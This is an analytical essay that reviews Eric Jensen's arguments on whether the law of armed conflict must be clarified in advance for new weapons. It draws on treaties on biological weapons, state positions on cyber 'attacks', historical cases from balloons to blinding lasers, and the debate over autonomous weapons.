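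A duty to weigh the risk that others will copy the malware is more plausible. *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026), an ICRC working paper, says that attackers must assess all reasonably foreseeable effects on civilians, direct and indirect. But it is discussing people who depend on damaged infrastructure. A stranger's decision to rebuild a weapon and commit a separate crime is a more remote effect, and a commander would struggle to quantify it. Feasible steps to prevent copying, such as encrypting the code or making it delete itself, are easier to require and to check. A duty to take them would be limited to what is practicable in the circumstances, which is how states generally understand "feasible".

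None of the three would have prevented the best-known case of reuse. In 2017 hackers published a tool, apparently stolen or leaked, that most experts attribute to the US National Security Agency. Others built it into the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted hospitals in Britain a month later. Article 57 governs how commanders carry out attacks and barely addresses how an agency stores its weapons.

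### Would the virus be legal to build?

Jensen asks near the start of his 2014 article whether a genetically coded virus is a lawful weapon. For states, the question has a short answer that makes much of the analysis of "attack" and "strike" unnecessary.

The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid poison and poisoned weapons, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans bacteriological methods of warfare. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also prohibits its members from developing, producing or stockpiling "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins" except for peaceful purposes such as medicine and protection. Nearly every state has joined it, including the United States. The convention makes no exception for a virus that would kill only one general, and a government would violate it by developing such a virus, even before using it.

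Jensen knew about these treaties. In 2013 he discussed them mainly as arms control, which he expected to lose value because it binds states but not someone working in a garage. In footnote 308 of the 2014 article, he acknowledges that some commentators think existing law already prohibits all genetic weapons. He quotes Louise Doswald-Beck, a leading scholar of the law of armed conflict, who called them "already prohibited in law". He replies that this view is "not universally accepted", but he does not name anyone who rejects it or give their argument. The objection is serious because it applies to his main example, yet he leaves it in a footnote.

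His point about non-state actors is stronger. The law of armed conflict binds rebel groups fighting a war, whereas the convention binds only states. But the convention requires its members to stop people on their territory from making these weapons, and since 2004 the UN Security Council has required every state to outlaw such work by non-state actors. Terrorists may ignore these rules, but they would also ignore a new definition of "attack". In any case, the United States is the one using the virus in Jensen's 2013 scenario.

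So the law already covers a state's use of the virus. It might not cover a swarm of tiny machines that did the same job, because a machine is not obviously a biological agent, although the ban on poison could apply if the machines delivered a toxin. No treaty bans malware, so the meaning of "attack" matters most for cyber operations.

### What became of "attack"

In a post published shortly before the 2014 article, Jensen argued that the legal term "attack" may be too narrow for cyber operations that involve no traditional violence but still leave a victim feeling attacked. He expected the answers for cyber operations to guide how the law treats later weapons.

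Most of the Tallinn experts had already gone a little beyond visible destruction, accepting that a loss of functionality can count as damage if someone has to replace physical components to restore the system. CCDCOE's *Scenario 28*, part of an online guide from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn, applies this to an operation that ruins computer consoles at a military headquarters and identical ones in civilian hands. On the majority's view, the operation would be an attack because nobody could repair the consoles, but it would not be one if a reboot had fixed them.

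The ICRC rejects that limit and regards an operation designed to disable a computer or network as an attack, whatever the means. Many governments have moved toward this view, though most have said nothing on the question. Biggio and Kastelic found 24 states that had mentioned it in their national positions. Twelve took a broad view, six required something like physical harm, and six left the matter open.

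States differ sharply on when loss of function makes a cyber operation an attack. For Israel, it matters only if physical damage causes it or is expected to follow, as when shutting off the power at a military airfield makes an aircraft crash. France counts any operation that stops equipment from providing its service, even temporarily and reversibly. Costa Rica thinks that locking up data with ransomware could qualify. Some positions are hard to classify. CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* places New Zealand among the states with a broad view, while Biggio and Kastelic place it among the restrictive ones.

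States also disagree about whether data is an "object" that the law can protect. Only eleven have addressed the question. Seven say yes, two say no because data is neither visible nor tangible, and two want more study. Biggio and Kastelic imagine malware that wipes the social security records in a data centre without damaging the building. On the narrow view, this is not an attack, and the commander need not weigh the loss of the records under the proportionality rule. On the broad view, it is an attack, and the records are civilian objects. The broad view can also help an attacker, because it makes military data a lawful target in its own right. If deleting that data would bring a similar advantage with less danger to civilians, the attacker may have to do so instead of destroying the building.

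The ICRC reports that cyber operations in recent wars have cut off power to hundreds of thousands of people, and it counts disruption without physical damage among the most important cyber threats to civilians. Some legal protections apply whether or not a cyber operation counts as an "attack". At the 2024 Red Cross conference, states called on warring parties to respect medical services and protect them from cyber operations as well as other operations. The ICRC and Geneva Academy have also studied civilians who take part in cyber operations, in *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations* (2025).

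The UN now has a permanent body for this discussion, called the Global Mechanism. The ICRC set out its legal priorities at the body's first substantive plenary in July 2026, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* (2026). The ICRC wants governments to discuss in more detail the limits on operations that cause non-physical damage, and to consider whether increasingly autonomous cyber tools need additional rules.

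Jensen was right that the old definition of "attack" would come under pressure, and states have responded by reinterpreting it without amending the treaty. But they have mostly argued about systems that stop working. A civilian computer that passes malware along loses no functionality if it still works normally, so infecting it would probably not count as an attack under France's interpretation or Israel's. Germany's wording might cover the infection because it includes harm to stored information, but only if adding a hidden file counts as harm.

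## What balloons, submarines and aircraft show about making law in advance

Early in his 2013 keynote, Jensen warned that lawyers making law in advance cannot simply declare a new weapon illegal and expect everyone to obey. His example was the crossbow. Tradition has it, he said, that a church council in Rome discussed the crossbow in 1139. The weapon was alarming because it let a peasant kill a knight from a distance. The council outlawed it, at least in wars between Christians, but Jensen said the ban "hardly survived the vote".

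It is not certain that the council banned crossbows. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, notes that the council's text condemns the art of "slingers and archers", and that, according to one commentary, the bishops were objecting to bets on archery at tournaments. From the late twelfth century until the fourteenth, the crossbow was the dominant hand-held missile weapon in most of western Europe, and some cities made owning one a condition of citizenship. So if the council did ban crossbows, the ban failed. That is weak evidence about treaties, though, because the rulers whose armies used the weapon had not signed anything.

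### What weapons reviewers need from the law

In the 2014 article, Jensen explained more fully what advance law is for. He used the term "signalling" for the guidance that states take from existing law while they develop a weapon. His main example is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States already required such reviews before the treaty came into effect, and each of its military services has a lawyer who carries them out. Article 82 adds a later check by requiring that commanders have legal advisers available when they use the weapon.

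A review works well only if the lawyer can find a rule that fits. One of Jensen's examples is electronic camouflage that projects an image of the surroundings onto a tank. Hiding a tank among trees is a lawful ruse. In a city, the same equipment could make the tank look like a parked car, and a crew that opened fire while disguised this way might be guilty of perfidy, which includes killing enemies by posing as a civilian. One country's reviewer might approve the system because soldiers can use it lawfully in a forest, while another might tell the engineers to remove the civilian images. Jensen worries that where no rule clearly applies, each lawyer or government must use its own discretion, so the law's limits apply unevenly.

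Jensen compares two attitudes to this problem to an ostrich and a butterfly. The ostrich, which in myth buries its head in the sand, stands for the view that the current rules are enough and that new technologies must fit them or go unused. Jensen prefers the *Heliconius* butterfly, which evolved alongside the passion vine. The vine developed toxins to prevent overfeeding, and the butterfly came to absorb them and use them against its own predators. He thinks the law should adapt to new weapons in a similar way.

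Jensen himself points out a weakness in the comparison. The butterfly adapted after the vine had changed, so perhaps states could also wait to adapt the law, as long as they then acted quickly. States make international law mostly through agreement and practice, and waiting would leave them the most freedom to develop new technology. Jensen answers that even a quick response would come too late for research and development, when states and their legal advisers most need guidance.

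That answer is good but incomplete. A lawyer can change a design much more easily than an arsenal, but the benefit depends on states carrying out serious reviews. Only a minority have publicly described a formal procedure, and states rarely publish the results, so one country's reviewers learn little from another's. People who write rules early may also misjudge what a weapon will do, a risk Jensen himself stressed a year later.

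### A century of new weapons

Jensen (2015), in *Emerging Technologies and LOAC Signaling*, looks at how states dealt with earlier inventions under the law of armed conflict (LOAC). He says that in each case people claimed existing law could not control the new weapon, and many of them wanted to ban it. He concludes that the warnings of catastrophe were "ill-founded", that existing law guided states adequately, and that governments should resist premature bans today. His argument is only legal, and he accepts that moral or political objections might still justify a ban.

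Jensen's first case is balloons. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, delegates considered a permanent ban on dropping projectiles from balloons "or other similar new methods" but agreed to a five-year ban so they could study the technology. In 1907 delegates extended it until the end of a third conference, which the First World War prevented. Germany, France and Russia did not join the extension, and the ban did not bind the warring parties once the war began. Jensen takes this as evidence that a ban on an effective weapon will not survive a war. He also approves of the delegates' decision to pause when they knew so little about the technology.

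But such a pause is itself early regulation. This one bound states before they had fought a major war from the air, and Watts cites it as evidence that governments were surprisingly willing to restrict new technology. The failure in 1914 is evidence against temporary bans that lapse or lose their members before states agree on a replacement, but it doesn't show that the delegates should have left balloons to the existing rules.

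The submarine case fits Jensen's conclusion worst. Britain's delegate at the Washington Naval Conference, Lord Balfour, called for a ban because he was sure that submarines would attack merchant ships unlawfully in the next war, as they had in the last. Other governments refused. The London treaty of 1930 and a protocol of 1936 later prohibited submarines from sinking a merchant ship without first putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. About forty states eventually accepted this rule. Jensen acknowledges that both sides almost completely disregarded it in the Second World War, but he still writes that the principle of distinction, properly applied, "was capable of preventing" the atrocities Balfour had feared.

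That may be true, but nobody applied it properly, and Balfour's prediction proved right. German U-boats sank merchant ships without warning throughout the Atlantic war, and the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the 1936 rules but did not punish him for it, partly because the British and Americans had fought in much the same way.

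The protocol required submarines to follow the established rules for surface ships instead of creating new law for them, which is what Jensen recommends doing with new weapons. He could fairly criticize the protocol as impractical, but that would not help his case much. A submarine has little room for survivors and is in danger when it surfaces. Watts reports the view of the military lawyer W. Hays Parks that the rules were a disguised attempt to make submarines useless after efforts to ban them had failed.

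For aircraft, the Washington conference called for new rules, and a commission of lawyers drafted some at The Hague in 1923. The draft prohibited bombing to terrorise civilians, but governments never adopted it, so only customary law governed air warfare in the Second World War. Jensen concludes that the law was "clearly capable, with some evolution" of regulating aircraft. But that evolution came after the bombing of Rotterdam, Hamburg and Tokyo, where American incendiaries probably killed more than 80,000 people in one night in March 1945. States did not explicitly ban treating a whole city as a single target until 1977. In 2014 Jensen himself had used the attacks on civilians in that war as an example of law coming too late.

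Jensen discusses nuclear weapons briefly. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them in extreme self-defence, when its survival is at stake. Jensen notes that states agree the general principles apply, and he expects developers who understand them to produce weapons that comply, particularly as nanotechnology changes the size and effects of the bombs. But the court's indecision leaves weapons reviewers with very little guidance. Since 2021 a treaty has banned nuclear weapons for the states that join it, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

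These cases support only the conclusion that states do not give up a weapon they expect to need, which is narrower than Jensen's conclusion. They do not show that the existing law was adequate, unless a law counts as adequate when it would have worked if obeyed. The submarine case is also a problem for Jensen's 2013 argument that states should clarify the law early, because the 1936 rule was clear and every major naval power knew it before the war, but none of them kept to it.

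### The blinding-laser ban

Jensen concedes that one early ban succeeded, though he treats it as a rare exception. In 1995 states prohibited laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, before anyone had used one in combat.

The 1995 treaty on blinding lasers also shows that a special treaty can clarify the general law, which bears on a wider argument Jensen relies on. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a reply to critics published on the day of Jensen's keynote, Schmitt (2013) argued that a weapon unable to comply with the law is already unlawful without a ban. If so, a special treaty would add little. But before 1995 states disagreed about whether blinding soldiers with a laser caused "unnecessary suffering", which the general law forbids, and two reviewers could have reached opposite answers in good faith. The treaty settled the matter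 while military laser programmes were still under way, providing the kind of early guidance Jensen asked for in 2014.

Watts explains why states accepted this ban when they had rejected so many others. A laser needs a clear line of sight, like a rifle, and could not reach enemies whom other weapons could not. Doctors had no way to restore the victims' sight. The negotiators also left armies free to use lasers for finding ranges and marking targets. From this and many other cases he draws six features that affect how willing states are to regulate a weapon:

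| Feature | States tend to resist regulation | States tend to accept regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | The weapon wins wars or reaches targets that others cannot, like nuclear weapons and submarines | It offers little military advantage, like gas |
| Novelty | Mixed record: states resisted early limits on submarines and nuclear weapons | They accepted early limits on bombing from the air and on biological weapons |
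| Deployment | Armies already hold it in large numbers, like landmines | Few armies have it yet, like biological weapons in 1925 |
| Medical compatibility | Field hospitals can treat the wounds, as with most bullets | The wounds defeat treatment, as with glass fragments that X-rays miss |
| Disruptiveness | It threatens the existing military order, like the crossbow | It leaves that order alone |
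| Notoriety | The public pays little attention | A campaign turns opinion against it, as with cluster munitions |

Watts admits that politics, timing and personalities may matter more than any of these, and that poison does not fit the scheme neatly. He also disagrees with Jensen more than Jensen's quotation of him suggests. Jensen quotes his remark that states now tend to "wait and see" before regulating novel weapons. But Watts's remark follows examples of states doing the opposite, and he thinks weapons that armies have not yet deployed are somewhat easier to restrict.

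The history of landmines and cluster munitions is an argument against waiting to regulate weapons. Campaigns against them started around 1970, when many armies already relied on them, and produced treaties banning them only in 1997 and 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem that when a technology is new, people can still control it but do not know its effects, and by the time they know the effects, it has become hard to control. In his 2015 article, Jensen concentrates on the first half of this problem and says little about the second.

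Some evidence supports him. The 1899 conference that suspended bombing from balloons also banned bullets that expand in the body. Armies had already used these bullets and the delegates had seen the wounds, but they were guessing about balloons. Britain objected that it needed the bullets in its colonies and did not join the ban until 1907, and the ban originally applied only to wars among its members. Yet it lasted, and Watts reports wide agreement that general use of such bullets is now unlawful.

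In 2015 Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presented the laser ban as a model for banning fully autonomous weapons. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, agreed that new regulation was needed but objected that the organisation had overlooked crucial differences between lasers and autonomous weapons. Watts's features suggest some of them. Armies see great military value in autonomy and already use some forms of it. Autonomous weapons cause ordinary bullet and blast wounds, and it is much harder than with lasers to separate the forbidden uses from the permitted ones. Of these features, only public opposition makes a ban more likely. Governments failed to agree on negotiating a treaty in November 2026, as one would expect from this list.

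The laser ban may not have been a good rule. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* points out that international law bans laser weapons designed to blind soldiers permanently but permits lasers that burn them to death, and asks whether it is wise to ban a specific technology in this way. A reviewer in 1995 knew what the rule was, but an early rule can also preserve a judgment that later looks odd.

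### Did Jensen change his mind?

Jensen said in 2013 that "the time to act is now" and that states should "seek solutions in advance of the situation". In 2015 he said they should resist "overregulating or banning new technologies prematurely". One can read these as the same position, that states should clarify the rules early without outlawing the technology. Jensen was already sceptical of bans in 2013, as the crossbow story shows, and the changes he discussed then concerned the meaning of general terms such as "attack" and "discrimination". In 2015 he still expected the law to evolve, and thought that applying it to new weapons would show when it needed to change.

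That is right about bans but not about whether the existing law is good enough. In Jensen's 2014 paper, the ostrich said that the current rules were sufficient and that weapons must fit them or go unused. Jensen came very close to that position a year later, when he wrote that the existing principles had been "sufficient" for the weapons of the past, and that states would have had to adjust or discontinue any balloons that could not comply.

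Jensen's use of a quotation also shows the change. All three articles quote Harold Koh, then legal adviser to the US State Department, on meeting "twenty-first-century challenges with twentieth-century laws". In 2013 Jensen used it to show that the law needed attention. In 2014 he applied it to a lawyer reviewing an unfamiliar weapon, who might have no clear rule to follow. In 2015 he returned to the same example but said that the general principles would guide the lawyer. He cited the Martens Clause, a provision more than a century old that appeals to "the laws of humanity" and "the public conscience" to protect people where no written rule applies. He added that the weapon would be legally reviewed again whenever armed forces used it, so that lawyers and developers would learn from experience.

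This is the weakest part of the 2015 article. The phrase "the public conscience" gives an engineer little guidance, and Watts finds that the vagueness of the general principles has greatly limited their effect on weapons. Jensen does not say why he had become more confident. A plausible explanation is that by 2015 governments were discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva, and that he worried more about a ban than about a gap in the law.

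### Who took up the argument

The 2013 and 2014 articles seem to have received little published discussion. GCRI, an institute that studies global catastrophic risks, hosted an online lecture by Jensen on the longer article in June 2013. Ryan Goodman, an editor of Just Security, recommended it to readers later that year when he introduced a guest post by Jensen. Neither GCRI nor Goodman tested the argument. Watts says that a talk Jensen gave in February 2015 inspired some of his ideas, but the article he cites is the 2015 one, for its history of the balloon declaration.

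Other scholars had reached similar views independently. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued in December 2012, two months before the keynote, that the United States should develop standards for autonomous weapons step by step and oppose a ban treaty. In 2014 Jensen wrote that they had made a similar argument "very effectively". He also cited people who wanted to go much further, including Rosa Brooks, who had called for a "radical reconceptualization" of the law of armed conflict.

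Crootof's later work offers a direct alternative to Jensen's 2015 conclusion, although she was not replying to him. In *International humanitarian law-making and new military technologies* (2022), she accepts that most of the existing rules apply to most new technologies most of the time, but she thinks some aspects of autonomous weapons require states to revise rules explicitly or write new ones. That is close to what Jensen believed in 2013. She also contributed a chapter on regulating new weapons to a 2019 book that he co-edited. *Killer Instinct Lethal Autonomous Weapons in the Modern Battle Landscape*, a student note in the Texas Law Review, goes further and proposes a disarmament treaty for autonomous weapons. It argues that the law of armed conflict depends too heavily on human actors, and on governments that have often broken it.

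Writers on military AI now often call for law in advance, usually without citing Jensen. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Lena Trabucco writes that the law must "anticipate, not follow, catastrophe". She starts from some of the same history, including the crossbow, but draws a different lesson from chemical weapons. States banned their use in 1925 but did not create an organisation to inspect stockpiles until the 1993 convention. Trabucco thinks this enforcement made the ban much stronger, and points out that inspectors cannot count algorithms the way they count shells. Jensen writes far more about what the rules should mean than about how anyone would check that states follow them.

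*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) focuses on weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions, and warns that they may be unreliable in unfamiliar surroundings, escalate a conflict unexpectedly and weaken human oversight. An early rule about reliability would have to specify how to test for it, because the general principles cannot provide a test. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, by contrast, Nathan Wood defends the existing law against critics who he thinks misunderstand what distinction requires.

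The 2022 article on law-making argues that new treaties on military technology are very unlikely, because states have unequal access to it and therefore different interests. It predicts that governments, experts and organisations will work instead through manuals, official statements and reinterpretations of existing rules. That would suit Jensen, who helped to write the Tallinn Manual. But the article warns that even this informal route is difficult, because accurate information about new military technology is hard to obtain. Lawyers can clarify the rules for a weapon in advance only if they know what it does, and the governments developing it often want to keep that secret.
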